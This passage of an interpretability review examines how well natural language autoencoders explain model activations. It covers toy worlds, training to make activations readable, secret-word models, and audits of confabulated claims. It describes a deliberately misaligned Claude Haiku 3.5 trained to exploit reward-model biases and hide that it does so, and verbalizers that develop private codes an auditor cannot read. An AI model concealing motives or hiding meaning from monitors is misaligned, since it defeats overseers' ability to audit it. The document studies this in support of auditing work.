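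Denamganaï tested a related kind of agreement by replacing an autoencoder's reconstructor with one from another family of autoencoders. For Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement was no worse than the original at using explanations to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of candidates. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the true account appeared word for word. The Qwen result suggests that separately trained models can interpret the explanations in much the same way, but it does not show whether separately trained verbalizers would have written the same explanations.

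The clearest sign of disagreement comes from very small models. Dingeto trained autoencoders on template stories in which a few slots, such as a name or a place, vary from story to story. For a slot that a linear probe could read perfectly from the activation, the share of the verbalizer's statements that were true ranged from 44% to 96% across seeds. If the best and worst verbalizers described the same stories, they would have contradicted each other on at least 52% of them, the difference between those two rates. Yet the reconstruction depended on what the verbalizer wrote in that slot in a similar share of cases in every run, between 76% and 88%. Dingeto also trained the target models from scratch, so part of the spread may come from differences between them.

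## Tests on models whose hidden content is known

Dingeto could count the mistakes of those small autoencoders because every story came from a template whose entries were recorded. Most real activations have no such record, so researchers choose the content themselves and know the right answer before the verbalizer produces an explanation. They invent a small world for a model to learn, or train an existing model to hold a particular secret, and then check whether the explanations contain that content.

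Sometimes a data set supplies the hidden fact. Bazzani and Mossing take activations from English essays by writers with nine different native languages and look for the writer's native language in the explanations. They also ask the target model for it directly, in 32 phrasings, to see how much the model states openly. Planting the fact gives more control, because the researcher can plant a different one and see whether the explanations change.

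### Stories with five blanks

Stories in the first of Dingeto's two toy worlds follow a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Each slot is filled from a list of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto trained a small target model from scratch on 120,000 of these stories and recorded its activation at the same point in each one. That point falls after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The generator picks the last two at random, so the activation cannot contain them. The second world, set in a marketplace, has two templates and a recording point that moves.

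The verbalizer and the reconstructor were language models with half a billion parameters. Their warm start used descriptions of complete stories, which taught the verbalizer to name an activity and an ending that it could not determine. After reconstruction training, it still confidently filled every slot. Dingeto measured reconstruction by cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match. The runs scored between 0.71 and 0.86.

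To find out which words the score depends on, Dingeto flips one claim at a time. Write $\tilde r(z)$ for the score of explanation $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ for the same explanation with claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative or, if $c$ was already false, by a different value. The grounding of the claim is the drop in the score:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. The edit must change only that claim. When a judge model wrote the edits for ordinary explanations, only 68.4% of them were valid, and the extra changes inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. With a second judge, 99.3% of the edits were valid. The toy worlds avoid this problem because a flip replaces one word with another from the same slot.

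A claim can be grounded or not, and true or not, which gives four cases. Three of them occur in a single explanation of a story about Mia, which scored 0.94:

| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | false, grounded |
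| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

A reader who took a large drop as a sign of truth would believe the three grounded claims, which are all false, and doubt the only true one. No claim was both grounded and true, the combination users of explanations hope for.

### False words that help the reconstructor

Mia's story was typical of all five runs of standard training, three on stories and two on marketplaces. In the slots with false wording of this kind, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by between 0.30 and 0.80. That difference sets a minimum for the troublesome case, because

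$$P(\text{grounded and false})=P(\text{grounded})-P(\text{grounded and true})\ \ge\ P(\text{grounded})-P(\text{true}).$$

At the upper end, then, at least 80% of the words in the slot were false and still mattered to the score.

A false word can help the reconstructor if the verbalizer uses it consistently. For example, the verbalizer could write "paint" for stories set in the forest and "juggle" for stories set at the market. The activity would usually be wrong, but the reconstructor would learn the place from it, and changing "paint" to "juggle" would move the reconstruction to the wrong region. In one marketplace run, the verbalizer used such wording in a slot whose true value the activation could not contain, so the word must have conveyed something other than its ordinary meaning.

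Since the activation gives no hint of the activity, the warm-start verbalizer has no reason to prefer one of the eight activities to another, so the warm start does little to prevent a private convention in such a slot. Swapping activities does not lower the text's likelihood, as swapping words would in most English sentences. Private conventions can therefore form more easily in the toy worlds than they would in ordinary text. Dingeto also trained the verbalizer by rejection sampling, which keeps the best-scoring texts and trains on them, instead of the reinforcement learning in the original recipe.

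To test whether the reconstructor in the five runs was simply sensitive to every word, true or false, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor, trained without any text from the verbalizer under audit. The share of grounded claims in the slots with false wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. If the independent reconstructor were merely weaker, true claims would also have lost their grounding, so the false words had a meaning that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor shared. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor was trained on sentences that put the slots in a different order and shared only the slot words with the originals.

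Replacing the original reconstructor with an independent one can detect a relabelling, which the ordinary score cannot. But the test is reliable only if the new reconstructor interprets the words correctly. In a toy world, researchers can train it on true descriptions. For a frontier model, it would probably learn from the same kind of warm-start texts as the original reconstructor, so the two could share a mistake.

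Private wording was only part of the problem, because the verbalizer also mostly failed to report information that the activation contained. In the marketplace world, linear probes could read some slots from the activation with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 5–10% of the time for the slots that precede the recording point.

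### Training the target model to be readable

After finding no change to the verbalizer that fixed the problem, Dingeto changed the target model. One method was to train it so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. At every strength Dingeto tried, this erased content that probes had previously recovered, because the training penalized whatever the reconstructions left out.

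The alternative, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), uses labels. During the target model's training, small linear classifiers called heads read its activation $h$ and predict facts $y$ that the researcher has chosen, such as the place and the object. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}(h,y),$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $w$ sets the weight of the second. The model therefore has to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Dingeto then measured success with newly fitted probes, because a head that had trained alongside the model might have developed a private convention of its own.

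This worked almost perfectly in the toy worlds. New probes read the chosen slots with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which lowers the probability of the right next token by about 0.1%. New verbalizers, trained exactly as before, stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and both the original and the independent reconstructor depended on it. For Mia's story, the verbalizer now wrote "forest" and "compass", and flipping either one lowered the score by about a third. It also wrote "juggle", which was true by chance, and "acorn", which was false, but neither affected the score.

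None of these runs produced false wording of the grounded kind. Dingeto had expected that labelling only some slots would move this wording into the others, but labelling even one slot prevented it, at least in the single world and seed tested. The reason is unclear.

RECAP's labels resemble the auxiliary variable in nonlinear independent component analysis, since both add outside information about each data point. The theorems about auxiliary variables cover recovering the sources but not naming them, whereas RECAP's labels come with names, so the head for places learns forest as "forest". Those theorems also concern fixed data, while RECAP changes the target model. No theorem guarantees that a verbalizer for the new model will use words in their ordinary sense, although it did in the toy-world experiments.

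The result was only partial on a real language model. Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a small open model, with heads that predicted which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. The measured increase in loss was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

| | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe separates present from absent words (AUC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
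| Share of stated words that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Share of stated words that were grounded, at a threshold of 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Share of present words that the verbalizer stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The verbalizer became far more truthful but was still wrong more often than right. By the inequality above, at least a third of the words it stated were both grounded and false. A probe that recovered as many of the present words as the verbalizer was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes to the training, but none made the verbalizer right as often as the probe.

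The probes may be the more useful product. On the Pythia model with RECAP, they ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. They also still detected false claims when Dingeto edited explanations to keep the reconstruction score high. But the benefit was limited to the chosen words, and for the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, the probes did no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the advantage also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads. Probes can also read facts that the model doesn't use. When Dingeto replaced activations that contained the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. RECAP therefore supports claims about what an activation stores, but only for facts that someone thought of beforehand, while auditors usually hope to find facts that nobody thought of.

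### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their autoencoder on a harder case, a model with a hidden motive that explains dozens of its odd habits. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned in two stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, which grade answers during training. The study supposedly found that reward models share 52 biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate and rating answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

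An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the target model's odd habits. The team chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the paper describing the planted motive. The agent could always talk to the target, and in different conditions it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. An audit succeeded only if the report went beyond listing the habits and established that the target had learned of its biases as a documented fact about reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports they graded by hand.

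Both autoencoders were trained on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3% of the time, whatever other interpretability tools they had. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the answer, and found explanations describing the habit as an example of "known reward model biases".

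The benefit depended on what else the agent could search. When agents had the complete training data, the natural language autoencoder still raised the win rate. When they had only the pretraining corpus, which included the invented documents, it added nothing, because they could search for "reward model" and find the Oxford study almost at once. Agents with only the pretraining corpus did better than those with the complete data, which expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The natural language autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it didn't help them find many more of the individual habits. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition.

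At a win rate of 12–15%, at least 85 audits in 100 still miss the answer. The improvement is nonetheless real, and it was measured against a known answer, which a plausibility score does not provide. It is less certain what the result implies about activations, because the team started the verbalizer from the misaligned model, whose weights already encoded the Oxford study before the verbalizer received any activations. A mention of reward-model bias could have come from the activation, or the activation might only have encoded "chocolate in a recipe" and the verbalizer added the rest from its weights.

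The successful verbalizer read activations from just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias, and the earlier study had found no such feature at later layers either. If a verbalizer's own memory and a mention of chocolate had been enough, the later layer should have worked too. This suggests that the earlier activations contained additional information, although the two sets of verbalizers were also trained separately, which could explain part of the difference.

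The same contrast shows how an auditor could miss the motive. Someone who had used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, would have found symptoms but no sign of their cause, and might have concluded that the model had no such motive. The team knew where to look from previous work on this model, but an auditor of a new model would have no such work to rely on.

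### The same text with different secrets

A cleaner test would use a verbalizer that had never learned the secret. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using twelve models that play a guessing game in which each gives hints about one secret word without ever saying it. The models were made by fine-tuning four open base models separately for "moon", "ship" and "snow". Each fine-tuning produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the base model. The team used the verbalizers Anthropic had released for the four base models without training them further, so neither the adapters nor the secrets influenced the verbalizers' weights.

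They then explained every token position in 384 transcripts. The secret word appeared in the explanations for 14–27% of positions, depending on the base model. The verbalizer could hardly have copied the word from the transcripts, since only three contained it. The word often appeared in explanations of positions before the model's reply. For Llama-3.3-70B, it appeared in the explanations for 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply.

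The most informative comparison uses only the text that is identical for all three secrets, namely the user's question and the standard markers around it:

| Base model | Own secret word, all text | Own secret word, identical text | Another model's secret word, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
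| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Within each row, the text and the verbalizer stay the same. Only the adapter changes, and it can affect the explanation only by changing the activation. So some of what the verbalizer writes comes from information that fine-tuning put into the target model's weights, which could not be produced by reconstructing the input text. This is much stronger evidence than a correct summary of a passage.

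The comparison also narrows the possible relabellings. A verbalizer that consistently swapped "moon" and "ship" would have written "ship" about the model hiding "moon". That almost never happened, so the verbalizers use these three words with their ordinary English meanings. Establishing this required knowing which word each model was hiding.

These results don't guarantee that any particular explanation is true. At one position in the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the verbalizer for Gemma-3-12B gave a different explanation for each of the three models. For "moon" it described a quiz with facts about "the moon/planet", for "ship" a word puzzle with definitions of the word, and for "snow" a game about winter weather. Each time, it picked up the right word but placed it in a document that didn't exist. A reader with only one of these explanations couldn't tell which part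 was correct.

Hindsight also raises the success rates, because Torrielli and colleagues knew the three words and searched for them. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has to notice that "moon" matters among all the other nouns, even though at least 73% of the explanations don't mention it. Repetition across positions would help if no other word recurred as often.

Even a correct word in an explanation gives little information about how the model is using it. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from describing its function, and "moon" may only identify the state. The explanation would contain "moon" whether the model was avoiding the word at that moment, choosing a hint, or merely carrying a trace of its fine-tuning that has no effect on the next token.

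### Subtracting one model from another

If a secret entered a model through fine-tuning, subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's should remove most of what the two have in common and leave the secret easier to see. For an input $x$ and a position $p$, the difference is

$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_p^{\text{base}}(x).$$

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such differences to the same four released verbalizers. Those verbalizers had been trained only on whole activations, so the team first tested them on activations made by addition and subtraction. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Over about 30,000 such combinations, the explanations contained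 the fourth word 80–87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies in which the third word alone never led the verbalizer to the answer. This is further evidence against private wording, covering several hundred common words, but it concerns isolated words and not the claims a sentence makes about them.

The team also measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of fine-tuned models. For 20 secret-word versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE was about 0.1 higher than for the base model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.31 on average when the prompts asked for the secret. Yet the Llama verbalizer could still name many of the secrets, so the lower score did not mean the relevant content was lost. But the original autoencoder was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens.

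Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for the secrets using 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a story about a lighthouse, and sampled four explanations of the difference at each position. They recovered the secret word for most of the 20 models of each kind. In most cases the best positions came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at those positions don't depend on what the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the secret without devising a clever question or having the model write anything.

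Words that suggest the model is concealing something, such as "hint" and "secret", tended to appear at different positions from the secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think a short explanation may have room for only one of the two concepts. An auditor may therefore see the secret word in one place and the signs of concealment in another, and have to infer that they belong together.

As a check for false successes, the team counted how often the explanations for each model contained the other models' secret words. Mostly they did not, but for Qwen2.5-7B the word "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations of models that were hiding something else, and "song" was also common. The verbalizer would therefore have seemed excellent at detecting the model whose secret was "book". Without the other 19 models for comparison, nobody could have told whether it had detected that secret or simply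 wrote "book" often.

Broader changes were harder to identify. The team examined three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. An agent read each method's output and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, which a grader scored from 1 to 5. The natural language autoencoder averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training. An agent limited to asking the two models five questions scored 1.80.

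The explanations usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. These labels probably come from the warm start. The agent mistook them for the main finding because they recurred. A general tendency to give reckless advice was easy to miss among them, while a planted secret word can still be noticed because it is one concrete noun.

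In a last experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the training with a bonus for naming the right word. They trained on six of the secret-word models and the analogies, then tested the verbalizer on seven models it had not seen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the share containing other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share containing the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. As with RECAP, the improvement came from labels. The result also depended on the size of the bonus. With half the bonus, the Qwen verbalizer began to write about hints and secrets at almost every position, whatever the input. These statements were true, since every model in the test was hiding a word, but they didn't help identify the word.

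## How many claims in released explanations are true

Ordinary text allows a broader test than a planted secret, which can be used to check only one word of an explanation. Anyone who has the passage can check most of what an explanation says about it. Several teams have used language models as judges to check explanations from the autoencoders that Anthropic built for its own models or released for open ones. The explanations usually get the subject right but most of the details wrong.

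### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages like those used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that each passage could confirm or refute, judged them, and sorted them by specificity. The team describes this judge as generally reliable, though it sometimes miscategorises claims. Their chart shows that the passages supported about 64% of thematic claims (such as that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty), 28% of claims about entities (such as that it mentions a Korean figure named Jungjong) and 24% of claims about details (such as an alleged quotation).

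About seven in ten of the names in these explanations are therefore wrong, though most of the errors are close to the subject. For example, one explanation included the claim that a text cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name for the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. The text was about Korean historical records and could easily have cited the Annals, but it did not.

The team explained each of the last ten tokens of a passage and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and when the team audits a model it gives more weight to a specific claim that recurs. This is a sensible rule, but the ten explanations are not independent evidence. The same verbalizer writes them all, so its biases can recur too. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer wrote "book" in 40% of its explanations of models that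 were hiding some other word.

### Audits of the open models

Lek and colleagues audited all four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each passage and its explanation, split the explanation into claims, and labelled each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. It counted reasonable inferences as supported and had to quote the passage whenever it labelled a claim supported or contradicted. In one passage, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell, and the judge marked these names as contradicted.

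The main measure, which Lek and colleagues call assertion risk, is

$$R=\frac{\text{contradicted}+\text{unsupported}}{\text{supported}+\text{contradicted}+\text{unsupported}}.$$

A second judge saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the passage. The same explanations did badly on the first test and well on the second:

| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Share of tokens in such claims | Questions about the passage answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
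|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The percentages depend on the audit. Dingeto examined the same Qwen autoencoder on web text and estimated that about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled explanations were false, about 18 points below the figure in the table. The two audits used different passages, judges and definitions. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two audits is therefore weak evidence that one verbalizer is more accurate than another. In both of these audits, though, a large majority of the Qwen verbalizer's claims were judged false.

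Blank and colleagues (2026) reached a similar verdict when they tested how well several methods read off intermediate variables. These are the values a model works out on the way to an answer, such as Texas when it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) notes that their work covered the open model Qwen3.6-27B. According to Denamganaï, who quotes them, nearly every explanation from a natural language autoencoder contained a claim that was "directly contradicted by the surrounding context". Most individual claims could still be true. If each explanation made ten claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of explanations would be free of errors.

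### What a mostly false explanation conveys

An example from Bazzani and Mossing helps explain how the same explanation can fail one test and pass the other. The source passage is an announcement of an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. It breaks off at "would like to raise awareness of". The verbalizer for Qwen3-8B described a student organisation at UC Berkeley, a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago, cultural lunches, and Korean students from China. None of this is in the passage. The explanation also correctly mentioned a university event, the Korean language, the aim of raising awareness, and the last words "awareness of".

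A judge that counts claims marks "UC Berkeley" as false, but a reader who believes it will also correctly believe that the text concerns an American university. Naming two wrong universities adds two errors to the count, even though each name conveys the right kind of institution. Someone with only this explanation could name the topic and the language of study and could probably recognise the continuation, but would place the university in the wrong city.

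The questions put to the second judge by Lek and colleagues were mostly of the sort that a gist can answer. They asked about topic, sentiment, tense, language and the like, for 1,344 passages in twelve data sets. To test for more than gist, the team also built 658 pairs of similar passages, each with a question that the two passages answer differently. If one passage said that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book, the question would be who lent it. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance. With the right explanation $z$, its gain in predicting the correct answer $y$ was

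$$U=\ln p(y\mid z)-\ln\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(y\mid z)=\tfrac12e^{U}.$$

For autoencoders that the team trained on three open models, the average gain was 0.19 to 0.29 after the warm start and 0.31 to 0.49 late in training. These gains correspond to the judge giving the correct answer a geometric mean probability of 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% late in training. The explanations therefore carry some information about who did what to whom, and reconstruction training adds more, but not enough to determine the answer reliably.

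Denamganaï separated gist from particulars more clearly, using real conversations. A judge given the released Qwen explanations ranked the true account of a conversation above accounts of other conversations in 86% of comparisons, counting ties as half. When the alternatives were versions of the true account edited to include one or two false claims, the figure was 62%, compared with 56% for a judge given the explanation of an unrelated conversation.

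### What the reconstructor depends on

The reconstruction scores may be high because the false sentences contain a hidden code. Tests on rewritten explanations count against this, at least for codes that depend on exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrase, reordering and translation caused only small losses, which did not grow over training. Dingeto made more destructive changes to explanations from the released Qwen verbalizer. Unaltered, these explanations scored 0.84 on the rescaled measure used for the toy worlds, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

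| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the content words being present in roughly their normal order, but it still works when the text is paraphrased. These tests would not detect a consistent swap of two names.

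A text can be accurate about the passage and still score low. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the passage itself, which contains no false claims about what it says, and it scored only 0.27. The score is low partly because the reconstructor learned from texts in the style of explanations, but Dingeto does not think style accounts for most of the shortfall.

Two of the rewrites by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted one another. The team attributes both losses to missing information. The second loss is more interesting because contradictory claims can't all be true. If an explanation placed an event at both Berkeley and Loyola, a coherent rewrite would drop at least one of them, removing a hint the reconstructor could use to place the event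 at a university.

In the same team's deletion test, true claims mattered most to the reconstruction, related false claims mattered less, and unrelated false claims mattered least. This is some evidence that true claims tend to be more useful for reconstruction. But the pattern was so noisy in individual passages that the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

Dingeto altered claims instead of deleting them. A language model picked out 1,517 salient, specific claims from the Qwen explanations, and another model replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05, the threshold for calling a claim grounded. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. Random noise rarely exceeded 0.017, so these drops were probably real.

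Both results can hold because deletion and alteration measure different things. Deleting "a Korean king named Jungjong" removes Korea, the monarchy and the name, while changing Jungjong to Sejong replaces only the name. Deleting a related false claim can therefore matter even when changing its details makes no difference.

The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some real dependence. In Dingeto's control, the activation was known to encode a topic, and a similar test based on the reconstruction found it only 28% of the time. If the flip test were equally insensitive to specific claims, the actual share would be about 7.5%, though this correction is rough because the control tested topics rather than specific claims. Redundancy could also hide dependence, because when five details in an explanation all suggest a Korean court, changing one leaves four that still do. Even if hardly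 any detail matters alone, the details matter a good deal together, since replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once considerably lowered the FVE of Anthropic's released autoencoders.

Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison between gist and specifics. Linear probes on the activation at a single position closed only about 6% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy for specific facts, compared with 18% for gist. Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the true answer was a single token, and found that a probe on the explained layer ranked that answer among its fifty most likely words for only 4.7% of them. Most of the missing specifics are apparently not in the activation in any form that a linear method can read. The verbalizer writes specific claims because the warm start trained it to, often without specific information to base them on.

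### Whether training makes explanations less truthful

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training for reconstruction should remove the false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic expected this, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The correlations between the FVE and their confabulation index were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, which appears to directly contradict the Anthropic result.

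Much of the clash disappears once one looks at what the index contains. It is

$$I(t)=\frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right],$$

where $R$ is assertion risk, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation (unclear wording, contradictions, repetition), and time 0 is the end of the warm start. Worse writing alone would raise it. Late in training, assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points in any of the three models, while the number of defects had risen by between 0.71 and 1.00 per explanation. The Qwen run finished with an assertion risk of 84% and 1.63 defects, so $R$ had grown by no more than about 15% of its starting value while $D$ had roughly doubled. Most of the rise in the index came from the writing. And a correlation measures how steadily two curves move together, not how far, so a small rise in false claims could produce a correlation of 0.96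 as easily as a large one.

On the writing there is no dispute, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw its quality decline steadily. What remains is whether the share of bad claims stays level or grows by several points, and here the studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Target models | Judge | What counts as a bad claim | Change during reconstruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
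| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Opus 4.6 audit | verifiably false | roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | three open models, 7 to 12 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | contradicted or unsupported | up by as much as 11 points |
| Retraining on 20,000 documents with the normal warm start | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | implausible or nonsensical | up from 79% to 92% |
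| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | incorrect, among claims about the text that the judge could grade | apparently down in the first 100 rounds |

The last entry is based on their statement that every evaluation improved sharply early in training, since claim accuracy was one of them. They measured claim accuracy on 1,000 documents, explaining one random position in each, and excluded uncheckable claims and predictions of what comes next.

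Model size may explain part of the difference. In the released open autoencoders, the two largest target models have the lowest assertion risk, but nobody has published a comparison of a small and a large model under the same judge. The definitions probably matter too, since a judge that penalises nonsense also penalises bad English.

The overall share of true claims can also fall without any kind of claim becoming less reliable. Suppose that thematic claims are true 64% of the time and details 24% of the time, as in the Opus 4.6 audit. An explanation with equal numbers of each would be 44% true. If training made the explanations more specific, so that three quarters of their claims were details, they would be 34% true. That ten-point drop is about the size of the largest rise in false claims that Lek and colleagues measured. Their explanations became better at distinguishing similar passages,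 which suggests they became more specific. Neither team breaks its trend down by type of claim, so it is a guess that this shift explains the trend.

The FVE rose in all of these runs, but the share of bad claims fell, stayed flat or rose depending on the run. Someone choosing between two checkpoints of a verbalizer therefore can't assume that the one with the higher FVE makes true claims more often.

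### Training for fewer false claims

Flow-NLA is a variant meant to improve the training signal, with a reconstructor that uses the explanation to help remove noise from an activation. Lek and colleagues found that, compared with their standard runs, it reduced assertion risk from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. It also reduced writing defects by between a third and a half. Accuracy on the questions about the passages changed by less than one percentage point, so the verbalizers had not simply become less informative. Their explanations were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for Gemma.

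These are the lowest rates of bad claims the team measured, but even in the best case three in five claims are still contradicted or unsupported. It is also unclear why the method helps, since its reward does not involve checking claims against the passage either. Lek and colleagues say they cannot credit the objective alone because there were also differences in how they ran the models.

A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing took verbalizers that had finished 500 rounds of training and trained them for 50 more with a second reward added. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9 after reading the passage and four sampled continuations of it. The team weighted this score to supply about half of the variation in the reward. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. Results clearly worsened on only one evaluation, which tested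 whether explanations mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations.

The timing of the penalty for false claims mattered. In an earlier attempt, the team applied it throughout training, and the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. Its explanation of the Cornell announcement no longer named the wrong universities, but described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in what was probably a university setting. This is less likely to mislead a reader, but also less informative. When the team applied the penalty only in a short final phase, vagueness rose less, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. If the activation doesn't contain the university's name, a vague explanation may be the more accurate one, though an auditor looking for a lead might still prefer a more specific one.

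Choosing among finished explanations reduces false claims less. When Dingeto sampled five explanations at a time and had a judge pick the most truthful, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Evidently, the verbalizer rarely produces explanations that are mostly true.

### Claims that the passage cannot settle

These percentages don't measure how often claims about the target model's processing are false. Lek and colleagues told their judge not to assess claims about hidden computation or future text. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge for their reward that neither credited nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, so training on that reward doesn't directly encourage or discourage such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results describe only confabulation about the input.

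Blank and colleagues think that if the verifiable claims are largely false, the unverifiable ones deserve little confidence. This is a reasonable starting assumption for an auditor, but the error rates for the two kinds of claim could differ in either direction. At the end of a line, a model about to rhyme on "rabbit" may represent that plan more strongly than a surname from forty words earlier, so the verbalizer might report the plan more reliably. Or the verbalizer might have learned to produce plausible motives from warm-start text written without access to any activation, in which case its claims about motives could be worse than its claims about names.

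Counting false claims also misses omissions. An explanation that never mentioned the reason for a model's answer could still get a perfect score. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, looked for such an omission in the released Qwen and Gemma autoencoders. Sood asked the models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a user's stated preference or a report that most people chose it. A model counted as swayed if its answer moved to the favoured option. Sood then used simple classifiers to try to recover three facts from the words of each explanation, which described the activation at the end of the prompt.

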